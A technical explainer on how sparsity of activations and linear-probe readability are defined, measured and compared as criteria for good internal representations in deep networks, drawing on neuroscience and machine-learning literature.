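# Sparse activation and linear readability as criteria for a good internal representation in deep networks

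## What the two criteria ask of a representation, and where they came from

A deep network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output, such as a label, through a chain of simple numerical steps arranged in layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectifier, max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input. The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector, and the vectors for a set of inputs are the layer's representation of those inputs.

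Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right often enough. It usually leaves open what the layers in between should contain, so researchers have looked for properties that mark a good representation. Activation sparsity is one: for any given input, only a small share of a layer's units is non-zero, or far from zero. If 50 units out of 1,000 are non-zero, the count of non-zero entries, written L0, is 50. (Sparsity of the weights is a different matter. A network with few connections can still have most of its units active.)

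The other property, linear readability, is how well a linear readout can predict a given label or quantity from the activations h₁, …, hₙ. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, w₁h₁ + … + wₙhₙ + b. To measure linear readability, researchers freeze the network's trained weights and fit only the w's and b. A readout used as a test in this way is called a linear probe. If the network's weights were not frozen, training could change the activations to suit the readout, and the score would no longer describe the original representation.

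### A four-point example

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the smallest problem that shows both properties. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The points (0,0) and (1,1) belong to class 0, and the points (0,1) and (1,0) belong to class 1. The inputs fully determine the class, but no linear readout can recover it from them because no line separates the classes. If w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b were positive on class 1 and negative on class 0, adding the two class 1 conditions would give w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two class 0 conditions would give w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, which is a contradiction.

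There are at least two repairs, and both work by adding dimensions.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Class | Product added (x₁, x₂, x₁x₂) | One unit per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,0,0) | (1,0,0,0) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0,0) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1,0,0) | (0,0,1,0) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (1,1,1) | (0,0,0,1) |

With the product x₁x₂ added as a third entry, the class is exactly x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. With one unit per pattern, the class is the sum of the second and third units. The product code is denser, but the difference in L0 is small in an example this size, with an average of 1.25 non-zero entries out of three, compared with one out of four. Writing the inputs as −1 and +1 shows more clearly that a readable code need not be sparse. All three entries of the product code are then non-zero for every input, and the class is still linearly readable because the product is −1 for class 1 and +1 for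 class 0.

A sparse code doesn't have to be linearly readable either. Suppose the original two inputs, coded as 0 and 1, are in a layer with 98 other units that respond to other things and stay at zero for these four patterns. On average, only one unit in 100 is active, which is very sparse, but a linear readout still cannot compute XOR.

The two repairs also differ in how many units they need as the number of inputs grows. With 20 inputs of −1 or +1, one extra unit, the product of all 20, is enough to identify the patterns with an odd number of −1s. A code with one unit per pattern needs 2²⁰ units, a little over a million, and a readout can learn each unit's weight only from an example of that unit's pattern.

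### Economy of nerve impulses

Sparsity as a criterion comes from the study of the senses. The physiologist Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode incoming messages so as to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. For F nerve fibres, R time slots per second and a probability p that a fibre fires in a given slot, the capacity is

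C = −F·R·[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

The capacity is highest at p = ½, and Barlow assumed that fibres normally fire less often than that. If F and R stay the same, a relay can reduce the unused capacity only by firing even less often. It does this by using the outputs with the fewest impulses for the most common messages.

Barlow worked this through for two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Suppose that both inputs fire rarely and that B hardly ever fires without A. To save impulses, the relay keeps both outputs silent for the most common input, which is silence in both fibres, and fires both outputs only for the rarest, which is B alone. The two remaining patterns each get an impulse in one output. Whichever way the relay assigns them, one output copies B and the other fires exactly when A and B differ, so a readout can now take XOR from a single fibre. But A is now the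 XOR of the two outputs, so no linear readout of the new code recovers it. A claim of linear readability therefore means little unless it specifies the quantity being read.

At the end of the paper, Barlow speculated that the highest levels of the brain might represent a whole sensory scene by the activity of very few units, perhaps only one at a time. Forty years later, in *Redundancy reduction revisited* (Barlow, 2001), he took back part of the argument, pointing out that compression in the engineer's sense makes a code less sparse. By the capacity formula, packing messages into as few channels as possible requires each channel to be active about half the time, which is a dense code. Compression also did not fit the anatomy, since about two million fibres run from the human eyes to the brain, but the first visual area of the cortex, V1, has about a billion neurons.

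Barlow kept the idea that few neurons should be active at once, but gave a new reason for it. An animal must count events to learn how often they occur and what follows them. In a dense code, each neuron is active for many different inputs, so the counts interfere with one another. Ten on-off units can give 1,024 situations distinct codes, but in the simpler of two models that he cites, reliable counting takes about as many units as there are situations. He also noted that impulses use energy, which is a separate reason to keep them few. He concluded that the best code depends on its use, which makes it hard to treat sparsity on its own as a mark of quality.

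### Sparse codes for images

In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned the idea into something a computer could optimise. They described an image patch I as a weighted sum of basis patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and searched for patterns and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

The first term, summed over pixels, is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, where λ sets its strength and σ is a scale. For S they tried functions such as |x| and log(1 + x²), which penalize activity spread over many coefficients more than the same amount of activity in a few. They conjectured that natural images have sparse structure, so that a few descriptors from a large set are enough to represent any one image.

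Olshausen and Field learned 192 patterns from 16 × 16 pixel patches of ten photographs of natural scenes. Most of the patterns were small, oriented and edge-like, at different scales, similar to the stimuli that simple cells in V1 respond to. Principal components analysis, an older method that removes correlations between coefficients but has no sparsity penalty, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and the vast majority of them don't resemble anything known in the cortex.

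The result is good evidence that sparsity captures something about natural images and about V1. It is weaker evidence for sparsity as a criterion of usefulness, because the only task Olshausen and Field gave their code was reconstruction. Their model is linear in the sense that the image is a weighted sum of the code's entries. They did not test the separate question of whether the identity of an object in the image is also a weighted sum of those entries.

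### Untangling objects

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) treats each glimpse of a scene as a point in a space with about a million dimensions, one for each nerve cell that carries signals out of the retina. As a face turns, moves or changes in size, its point travels over a curved surface called the object's manifold. In the retina's signals, the manifolds of two faces are tangled like two sheets of paper crumpled together. They do not cross, so the information that distinguishes the faces is present, but no flat boundary can separate them. On this view, recognition is a problem of format, and the visual system solves it by re-representing the image in stages until a flat boundary can separate the manifolds.

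DiCarlo and Cox used a linear classifier as the test for two reasons. A single neuron can plausibly compute a thresholded weighted sum, so the next cell can use a linearly readable representation directly. And because a linear classifier is weak, its success can be attributed mainly to the representation. Their main evidence came from recordings in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the visual pathway for objects. From the firing rates of about 200 neurons there, linear classifiers identified an object's category accurately despite changes in position and size, and non-linear classifiers did not do substantially better. The same linear classifiers failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size. This comparison is limited because the V1 cells were simulated and 200 cells are a tiny sample of such a large area, but the IT result does not depend on it.

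They also showed that readable representations can differ in what else they keep. If every unit responds to one face and ignores changes in its pose, each manifold collapses to a point, so identity is easy to read but pose is lost. In a simulated population of 500 units with only limited tolerance to such changes, the manifolds were flat and separate, and both identity and pose were recoverable. A probe for identity alone would succeed in both cases and so would not detect the loss of pose in the first.

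Olshausen and Field treat V1 as the model case of a sparse code, while DiCarlo and Cox treat it as a stage at which objects are still tangled. These descriptions are compatible because sparsity and readability are different properties, and a sparse code for edges need not make objects readable. DiCarlo and Cox thought that sparsity might help with untangling. V1 has roughly 100 times as many neurons as the retina has output cells, and they suggested that spreading the data over this larger space, with few units active for each image, makes flat boundaries easier to find. They offered this as a possible mechanism but did not test it, and the theory of such expansions came from others.

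### The case for sparsity in deep networks

Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, brought these ideas to the layers of deep networks. Earlier sparsity penalties had left units with small but non-zero activations. A rectifier outputs exact zeros, and at random initialization it does so for around half of the hidden units. Rippel (2013), in *On representation and sparsity*, explains that this difference matters because a unit squeezed into a narrow range around zero can still carry as much information as before, and a later stage can learn to scale its activations back up.

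Glorot and colleagues gave four arguments for sparse representations. One is that sparsity helps with disentangling, the separation of the factors that make inputs differ, such as lighting and shape. Almost any change in the input alters most entries of a dense representation, whereas a small change leaves roughly the same units active in a sparse one. This argument depends heavily on their condition that the representation also be robust to small input changes. Another argument is that inputs contain different amounts of information, and a representation with a variable number of active units can use more of them for a complicated input.

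They argue that sparse representations are more likely to be linearly separable "simply because the information is represented in a high-dimensional space". This argument depends more on the number of dimensions than on how many activations are zero. The product code for XOR also becomes linearly readable through an added dimension, and it can be fully dense.

The remaining argument is about how much a code can express. With 100 on-off units, a code with one active unit has 100 possible patterns, a code with exactly five active has about 75 million, and a dense code has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Sparse distributed codes can express many more patterns than codes with one active unit but far fewer than dense codes, and Glorot and colleagues presented them as a possible compromise. They also warned that too much sparsity may hurt prediction, because it lowers the model's effective capacity for a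 given number of units. In their trials on handwritten digits, accuracy stayed roughly steady until about 85% of activations were zero.

A year later Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, set both criteria within a longer list. They named ten general assumptions about the world that a good representation could exploit:

- similar inputs call for similar outputs (smoothness);
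- several separate factors generate the data;
- abstract concepts build on less abstract ones;
- factors that explain the inputs also help to predict the labels;
- different tasks share factors;
- data concentrate near surfaces of low dimension;
- categories form separate clusters;
- neighbouring moments and places tend to share their content;
- only a few factors matter for any one observation (sparsity);
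- the factors relate to one another in simple, typically linear ways.

Anyone who puts a linear predictor on top of a learned representation makes the last of these assumptions. All ten are assumptions about data, and sparsity improves a representation only where the assumption behind it is right. Bengio and colleagues saw most of the ten as aids to disentangling, and advised keeping as much information as practical because nobody knows in advance which factors a later task will need. They left open how to turn that aim into a training objective.

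### Three purposes

People use the two criteria for different ends, and evidence that serves one of these may be worth little for another.

Some people want to use these criteria to predict task performance. Bengio and colleagues consider a representation good if it is useful as input to a supervised predictor. Linear readability measures this almost directly when the predictor is linear and the label is the one the task needs. It is a less reliable guide if the task needs a different label or if the whole network will be trained further. Sparsity is related to performance only indirectly, through arguments like those of Glorot and colleagues, and only a comparison of networks that differ in sparsity can show whether those arguments hold.

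Others want to understand the network. Five active units are easier to explain than 1,000, but only if each stands for something a person can describe. Barlow's economical code suggests that they may not. He predicted that its outputs would correspond to complex features of the input, and his own example is a fibre whose activity makes no sense in terms of A or B alone. A linear probe can combine all the units, so it relies less on what each one represents, but the researcher must know beforehand which quantity to look for and have labels for it.

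The third purpose is to save computation, and what the units mean doesn't matter for this. An exact zero adds nothing to the next layer's weighted sums, so a program can skip it. If 95% of a layer's activations are exactly zero, the program can skip up to 95% of the multiplications in the next layer. It can't skip activations that are small but nonzero, such as 0.001, without changing the sums.

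## Measuring how sparse a representation is

A layer's activations form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. A unit fires when its output is not zero. Per-input sparsity, which neuroscientists call "population sparseness", is how few units fire for a given input, and is measured along a row. Per-unit sparsity, or "lifetime sparseness", is how few inputs make a given unit fire, and is measured down a column.

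The average share of units that fire per input always equals the average share of inputs that make a unit fire, since both are the share of non-zero entries in the whole table. But two layers with the same average can differ greatly in how often individual units fire. Suppose two layers of ten units each receive the same ten inputs. In layer A, each input makes exactly one unit fire, a different one each time. In layer B, one unit outputs 1 for every input and the other nine are dead, always outputting zero. L0 is 1 for every input in both layers. But layer A's output identifies the input, while layer B gives the same vector for all ten, so no readout could tell them apart. Every unit in layer A fires for 10% of inputs, while layer B has one unit that fires for 100% and nine that never fire.

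Dead units also make a layer look sparser than it is. If 50 of a layer's 100 units fire for each input, half the layer is active. Adding 900 dead units lowers the share to 5% without changing the code. A unit with a constant nonzero output has the opposite effect. It adds one to L0 but doesn't extend what a linear readout can do, because the readout already includes a constant.

The mismatch also occurs in less contrived cases. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development*, a study of simulated V1 cells, notes that the two kinds of sparseness are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. Per-unit sparsity also differs from class selectivity, which depends on labels. For example, a unit that fires only for one photograph of a dog and one of a car is sparse but not class-selective.

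### Four measures and three vectors

L0 is a count, so an activation of 0.001 adds as much to it as an activation of 100. The other common measures depend on how unequal the activations are. One of them, for a layer of d units, is the ratio

r = (Σ|hᵢ|)² / (d · Σhᵢ²).

The value of r runs from 1/d, when one unit is active, to 1, when all the activations have the same size. If k units share one non-zero value and the rest are zero, r is exactly k/d, so d·r can be read as an effective number of active units. *Rectified LpJEPA* (Kuang, Dagade and colleagues, 2026) reports r next to L0/d for networks trained on images. *DeepHoyer* (Yang, Wen and Li, 2019) uses d·r as a substitute for L0 to train networks with few non-zero weights. L0 provides no useful gradient for training because it stays the same when a non-zero weight changes slightly, whereas d·r changes smoothly almost everywhere.

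Neuroscientists call the ratio the Treves–Rolls measure and write it as (Σrᵢ/n)² / (Σrᵢ²/n), where the rᵢ are firing rates. This is the same quantity when no activation is negative. They apply it along a row, with n units, or down a column, with n inputs. Vinje and Gallant changed the ratio r to (1 − r)/(1 − 1/n), so that 0 is dense and 1 is as sparse as possible. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses this form for both kinds of sparseness.

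Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, uses the same two sums without squaring the ratio:

Hoyer = (√d − Σ|hᵢ| / √Σhᵢ²) / (√d − 1).

This also runs from 0 for equal activations to 1 for a single active unit. The Gini index comes from economics, where it measures how unequally a population's wealth is spread. After sorting the absolute activations from smallest, c₁, to largest, c_d,

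Gini = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / Σc) · (d − k + ½)/d.

It is 0 when all the activations are equal and 1 − 1/d when only one is non-zero.

| Activations | L0 | Ratio r | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (3.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

L0 and r fall as a vector becomes sparser, while the Hoyer and Gini values rise. L0 groups the middle vector with the dense one, and the other three measures place it close to the sparse one. The right measure depends on the purpose. A program that skips exact zeros saves no computation on the middle vector, but someone trying to explain the layer might reasonably start with that vector's one large activation.

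The graded measures can also make a layer appear sparse when one unit always has a large output. Suppose one unit in a layer of ten outputs 100 for every input and the other nine output 1. Then r is 0.12, close to its minimum of 0.1, although all ten units are active and the large one carries no information.

### Six axioms

In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2009) compared common measures against six properties they thought any such measure should have. Four came from economists' work on inequality, which explains some of the properties' names. The table applies the properties to non-negative activations.

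| Axiom | Change to the vector | Required effect on sparsity | L0 | Hoyer | Ratio r and Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move part of a larger entry to a smaller one, leaving the larger one ahead | Falls | Fails | Passes | Pass |
| Scaling | Multiply all entries by a positive number | None | Passes | Passes | Pass |
| Rising Tide | Add the same positive number to unequal entries | Falls | Fails | Passes | Pass |
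| Cloning | Append a copy of the vector to itself | None | Fails | Fails | Pass |
| Bill Gates | Keep increasing an entry that is already large enough | Rises | Fails | Passes | Pass |
| Babies | Append a zero | Rises | Passes | Passes | Pass |

The results for L0, Hoyer and Gini come from the preprint of Hurley and Rickard (2008), where L0 counts zeros so that a higher value means sparser. L0 fails Robin Hood because changing (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) doesn't change the number of zeros. It fails Cloning only because it is a count, and dividing by d fixes that. Hoyer's measure fails Cloning because its scale depends on √d. For example, (1, 0) scores 1, but (1, 0, 1, 0) scores 0.59.

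The preprint found that only the Gini index passed all six axioms. The published version added a family of measures that also pass, the pq-means with p ≤ 1 and q > 1. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related index and proves that it, too, meets all six. With p = 1 and q = 2, this index is 1 − √r, which ranks vectors in the reverse order of r, so r also passes once its direction is reversed.

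The preprint's table appears to be wrong in listing √Σhᵢ² / Σ|hᵢ|, which equals 1/√(d·r), as failing Rising Tide. On the preprint's own test vectors, this quantity falls from 0.657 for (1, 3, 5) to 0.637 for (1.5, 3.5, 5.5), as the axiom requires.

The axioms rule out some measures but do not identify a best one. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) constructs a family of measures that satisfy all of them, including the Gini index. Measures that satisfy the axioms can also disagree about which of two vectors is sparser. For (1, 1, 1, 7), r is 0.48 and the Gini index is 0.45. For (0, 0, 1, 1), both are 0.5. So (1, 1, 1, 7) is sparser by r, which falls as sparsity increases, but less sparse by the Gini index, which rises.

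The Babies axiom, which says that appending a zero makes a vector sparser, is also questionable for deep networks. It makes sense for a signal, where another zero means the same content takes up a smaller share of the entries. In a layer, the appended zero may be a dead unit, which would improve the layer's score on every measure that satisfies the axiom.

### Near-zero activations and thresholds

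Many recent networks replace the rectifier with a smooth function such as GELU, defined as x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For incoming sums of −1, −3 and −4, the rectifier outputs 0, but GELU outputs about −0.159, −0.004 and −0.0001 respectively. GELU outputs exactly zero only if the sum is zero or so negative that the computer rounds the result to zero. A layer of 1,000 GELU units therefore has an L0 of about 1,000 for almost any input, which makes L0 useless for comparing how sparse such layers are.

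The usual remedy is to count only the activations whose size exceeds a threshold, but the count then depends heavily on the threshold. If the sums entering a GELU layer follow a standard normal distribution, about 98% of its units count as active at a threshold of 0.01, 77% at 0.1 and 37% at 0.2. The count also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's output unchanged but can push many activations over the threshold. In Hurley and Rickard's comparison, L0 with a threshold satisfies only the Babies axiom.

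A threshold can also exclude activations that matter. Suppose one unit outputs 5, another 1,000 output 0.05 each, and a readout gives them all a weight of 1. At a threshold of 0.1, only one unit counts as active, yet the small activations contribute 50 to the readout's total of 55. The effective number of active units, d·r, is 110.

Rippel's warning about units squeezed towards zero also applies to GELU, since it maps −3 and −4 to different values. His criterion is that inactive units carry little or no information, so they could be held at any constant, such as π, instead of zero. A direct check is to set all activations below the threshold to zero and measure how much the network's output changes.

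Kuang and colleagues' results show why it helps to report more than one measure. Three of the methods they compare, VICReg, SimCLR and LeJEPA, train image networks without labels and put no rectifier on the final features. L0/d is 1.0000 for all three, but r is 0.80 for VICReg, 0.63 for SimCLR and 0.64 for LeJEPA. LeJEPA pushes its features towards a normal distribution, for which r is 2/π, or about 0.637, so its r mostly reflects the shape of that distribution. Methods can also differ in L0/d but have almost the same r. One version of Kuang and colleagues' own rectified method has exact zeros in 13% of its entries, but its r is 0.63, close to LeJEPA's.

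### The choice of axes

All of these measures treat the units as given. The same information can be written along other axes, and a rotation is enough to change its sparsity completely. Take the 4 × 4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2:

```
          1   1   1   1
Q = ½ ×   1  −1   1  −1
          1   1  −1  −1
          1  −1  −1   1
```

The rows of Q have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so multiplying by Q rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. It turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2). L0 rises from 1 to 4 and r from 0.25 to 1, so both measures go from their sparsest possible value to their densest.

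Rotating the activations does not change what a linear readout can predict from them. Because Q preserves angles and lengths, w·h = (Qw)·(Qh) for any weights w and activations h. A readout with weights w on the original activations therefore makes the same predictions as one with weights Qw and the same constant on the rotated activations. For example, the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) applied to the original activations (4, 0, 0, 0) give 4, and the rotated weights (½, ½, ½, ½) applied to the rotated activations (2, 2, 2, 2) also give 4.

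The XOR example shows this for a whole representation. In the code with one unit per pattern, the class is the sum of the second and third units. After rotation, all four entries are ½ or −½ for every pattern, and the class is the first entry minus the fourth. The first entry is always ½. With the inputs written as −1 and +1, the other three are −x₂/2, −x₁/2 and x₁x₂/2. The sparse and dense repairs of XOR are therefore the same code along different axes, apart from scale, signs and a constant unit.

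Sparsity depends on the choice of axes, so rotating a representation can make it denser. Rotation does not change the score of the best linear readout, so we cannot conclude from a high probe score that a representation is sparse. A trained probe's score also stays the same under rotation if training penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged. A penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, however, depends on the axes.

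A network's own axes aren't arbitrary, because a rectifier acts on each unit separately, and rotating the weighted sums before they reach it would change what the layer computes. But a layer that looks dense along its own units may still have a sparse description along other directions, which is what sparse autoencoders look for.

### Sparsity of the labels

*Sparsity-Probe* (Ben-Shaul and Dekel, 2021) measures the sparsity of the labels as a function of position in a layer's activation space, rather than the sparsity of the activations themselves. Its score measures how few steps it takes to describe that function, using only the training data.

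For each layer, they pair every training input's activations with its label, written as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They then fit three decision trees, each up to 15 levels deep. A tree splits the activation space into two regions, choosing the split that leaves the labels on each side as uniform as possible, and repeats this within each region. Every new region Ω′ inside a parent region Ω adds a correction to the description: the average label in Ω′ minus the average label in Ω. Ben-Shaul and Dekel call these corrections wavelets, after a method of image compression that also refines a coarse average step by step. The size of a correction is

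‖ψ‖ = ‖E(Ω′) − E(Ω)‖ · |Ω′|^½,

where E is the average label vector in a region and |Ω′| is the region's volume. If one split separates two classes completely, all later corrections are zero and the description is very sparse. If the classes are interleaved, corrections continue deep into the tree.

To turn the corrections into a score, they compute

N_τ = (Σ ‖ψ‖^τ)^(1/τ)

for values of τ between 0 and 2. As τ approaches zero, the sum inside the brackets approaches the number of non-zero corrections, which is L0 again, now counted over corrections rather than units. In theory, the quantity of interest is τ*, the smallest τ at which N_τ stays finite for an unlimited tree. A real tree has finitely many regions and always gives a finite value, so Ben-Shaul and Dekel estimate τ* from the part of the curve where N_τ rises very steeply as τ falls. The layer's score is α* = 1/τ* − ½, and a higher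 score means a simpler arrangement of classes.

Unlike a count of active units, the score depends on the labels. Relabelling the inputs can change α* without changing any activation. A fully dense layer can score well if its classes are clearly separated, and a layer with one active unit per input can score badly if each unit fires for a mixture of classes. The score also differs from linear readability. Ben-Shaul and Dekel tested it on three artificial two-class datasets, including a pair of interlocking spirals, where the class boundaries are curved and linear classifiers fail. Their estimates of τ* ranged from 0.93 to 0.99, consistent with their theoretical expectation of at most 1 for smooth boundaries.

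On real networks, the score α* mostly tracked test accuracy. For VGG image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, it was generally higher in deeper networks. It improved little between 16 and 19 layers, where test accuracy was also similar. Ben-Shaul and Dekel also trained five versions of a seven-layer network, each with a different activation function, on MNIST-1D, a small dataset of one-dimensional signals. The final scores ranked the five versions in the same order as the test results. In another trial, they damaged the fourth layer by making it skip part of its input. The score dropped sharply at that layer, so they could locate the fault without any test data.

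These experiments are small, with three training runs per model and a handful of models in each comparison. They support using α* to find a badly designed layer, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace a test set, because some of the faults, such as an activation function that outputs only 0 or 1, would probably have lowered training accuracy too. A harder case is a network that fits its training data but fails on new data. For example, a network that had memorised randomly assigned labels could still separate its training classes neatly and get a good α*. Ben-Shaul and Dekel report no test on such a network.

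## Measuring what a linear readout can recover

A linear probe can show that a network has only memorised its training labels, which α* may not detect. This requires scoring the probe on inputs that were not used to fit either the network or the probe.

### The probe protocol

The usual procedure for a class label largely follows Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*:

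1. Freeze the trained network.
2. Run labelled inputs through the network and store one layer's activations. Storing them saves time. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, but could read the stored activations of 6,000 images a second from disk.
3. Fit a linear classifier. For D classes it computes D weighted sums, Wh + b, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. Training minimises the average of −log p for the correct class, plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. This penalty discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the sample.
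4. Repeat the fit for several values of λ and keep the one that does best on separate validation data.
5. Report the accuracy on test data that steps 3 and 4 did not use.

Alain and Bengio limited overfitting differently on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by using 10,000 validation images to decide when to stop training the probe. With either method, fitting the probe is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. A probe with hidden layers doesn't have this guarantee.

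The score measures what information a layer contains, not whether the network uses that information or how well the network would perform after fine-tuning.

### Layers, pooling and the number of labels

Alain and Bengio put probes on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The probes' validation error fell almost continuously from the pixels to the last block of layers.

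| Position in the network | Size of the output | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 1 | 28 × 28 × 256 | 0.94 |
| Block 7 | 28 × 28 × 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 13 | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 16 | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 0.31 |

No layer can hold more information about the class than the pixels do, so the later layers must make that information easier to read. Scores by layer can also locate faults. Alain and Bengio built a deliberately bad 128-layer network with a shortcut past the first half. It trained successfully, but the probes detected no useful signal passing through the bypassed half.

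The comparison between layers isn't entirely fair, however. Block 1 outputs 200,704 activations, too many to probe conveniently, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over the image into one number. This gives the probe 256 inputs at block 1 and 2,048 at block 16, and some of the fall in error may come from the extra inputs. On another image network, Inception v3, they instead gave each probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, which was a quarter of the activations at some positions and about 0.2% at others. They conceded that no simple choice was fair. Pooling also discards spatial positions, so a pooled probe may miss a label such as "the dog is on the left" even if the layer contains that information.

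A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of labelled inputs. With d activations and a constant, a linear readout can fit any two-class labels on up to d + 1 inputs, unless their activation vectors are affinely dependent (for example, if three lie on one line). A probe on 2,048 activations can therefore reach 100% training accuracy on 2,000 inputs with random labels. More labels make the test score more reliable, but they can hide differences between representations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) recounts an earlier result by Zhang and Bowman, whose probes tagged words almost equally well from trained and untrained networks when they had plenty of labels. They found a clear advantage for trained networks only when the probes had few labels.

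### What the ridge operator does

Normalization changes the score because of the penalty. A weak activation needs a large weight to have any effect, and the penalty makes large weights expensive. Ridge regression, which predicts numbers by minimising squared error, shows this exactly. Let X be the table of activations, with n rows for inputs and d columns for units, each column shifted to have mean zero, and let y be the n target values. The weights that minimise (1/n)‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖² are w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy. The readout's predictions Xw are therefore Ky, where

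K = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

K takes any column of targets and returns the predictions of the best ridge readout for those targets. K depends only on the activations and λ, so a researcher can compute it before choosing a label.

Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, writes K in this form and analyses it by splitting X into perpendicular patterns across the inputs, each with a strength σ. K multiplies the part of y that lies along a pattern by

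q = σ² / (σ² + nλ)

and removes any part of y that lies along none of them. With nλ = 1, a pattern of strength 3 keeps 90% of its part of y, one of strength 1 keeps half, and one of strength 0.1 keeps about 1%.

In XOR with inputs of −1 and +1, the target is the product x₁x₂. If X contains only x₁ and x₂, the target is orthogonal to both columns, so Ky is zero for all four inputs. Adding the product as a third column makes the target a pattern with σ² = 4, so with nλ = 1 the readout returns 80% of it. If the network output the product at a tenth of that size, σ² would be 0.04 and the readout would return only 4%. The sign would still be right on these four noise-free points, but noise in the data could easily hide a signal this small. Standardising each column to variance 1 before fitting restores the 80%, but it also amplifies any weak unit that carries only noise, so standardising is not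 always better.

K gives predictions for the same inputs that the readout was fitted to, and it is no substitute for a test on new ones.

### From readouts to measures of similarity

If two networks process the same inputs, comparing their K operators shows how far their readouts agree. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, fit a readout from each representation to the same targets z, multiply the two predictions for each input, and add up the products to get zᵀK_X K_Y z. If the targets are random, with uncorrelated entries of variance 1, the average of this sum is Tr(K_X K_Y).

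Harvey and colleagues allow a penalty on the size of a linear readout's weights and another on the size of its predictions. By changing these penalties, they recover several measures researchers already used to compare networks.

| Measure | What the penalty acts on | Weight of a pattern with strength σ |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) | Predictions | The same for every pattern |
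| GULP | Both | σ² / (σ² + nλ) |
| Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) | Weights | Proportional to σ² |

CCA and CKA rescale the average agreement to lie between 0 and 1. GULP is a distance based on the average squared difference between the two sets of predictions.

An average over all possible targets can hide a large difference on the one that matters. For example, the XOR inputs (x₁, x₂) and the same inputs with a third entry of 0.1·x₁x₂ have a linear CKA above 0.9999, because the third entry is so small. Yet a linear readout with little or no penalty recovers XOR perfectly from the second representation and not at all from the first.

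These three measures also cannot distinguish a sparse representation from a dense rotation of it because, as Deshpande notes, rotating the activations leaves K unchanged. The Procrustes distance cannot either, because it is the distance that remains after the best rotation of one representation onto the other. Harvey and colleagues prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar readouts on average. The converse holds only if the two operators differ in few directions.

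### Separating the representation from the probe

Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network. Hewitt and Liang instead compared them to craftspeople, because a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the representation. Researchers have developed several checks to separate these two influences.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much of the score is due to training. On MNIST, Alain and Bengio's probes had a test error of about 8% on the pixels, and layers with random weights reduced this to 2%. Random layers don't always help. In *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*, Montavon, Braun and Müller used a non-linear readout limited to 16 dimensions, also on handwritten digits. The first layers of an untrained convolutional network, which applies the same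 small filters across the whole image, slightly improved the readout's score. In an untrained fully connected network, each further layer made the score worse. A baseline with a different architecture could therefore make the effect of training look larger or smaller than it is.

A control task corrects for what the probe itself can memorise. Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context. The real task was to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word has in its sentence. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

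| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix of rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

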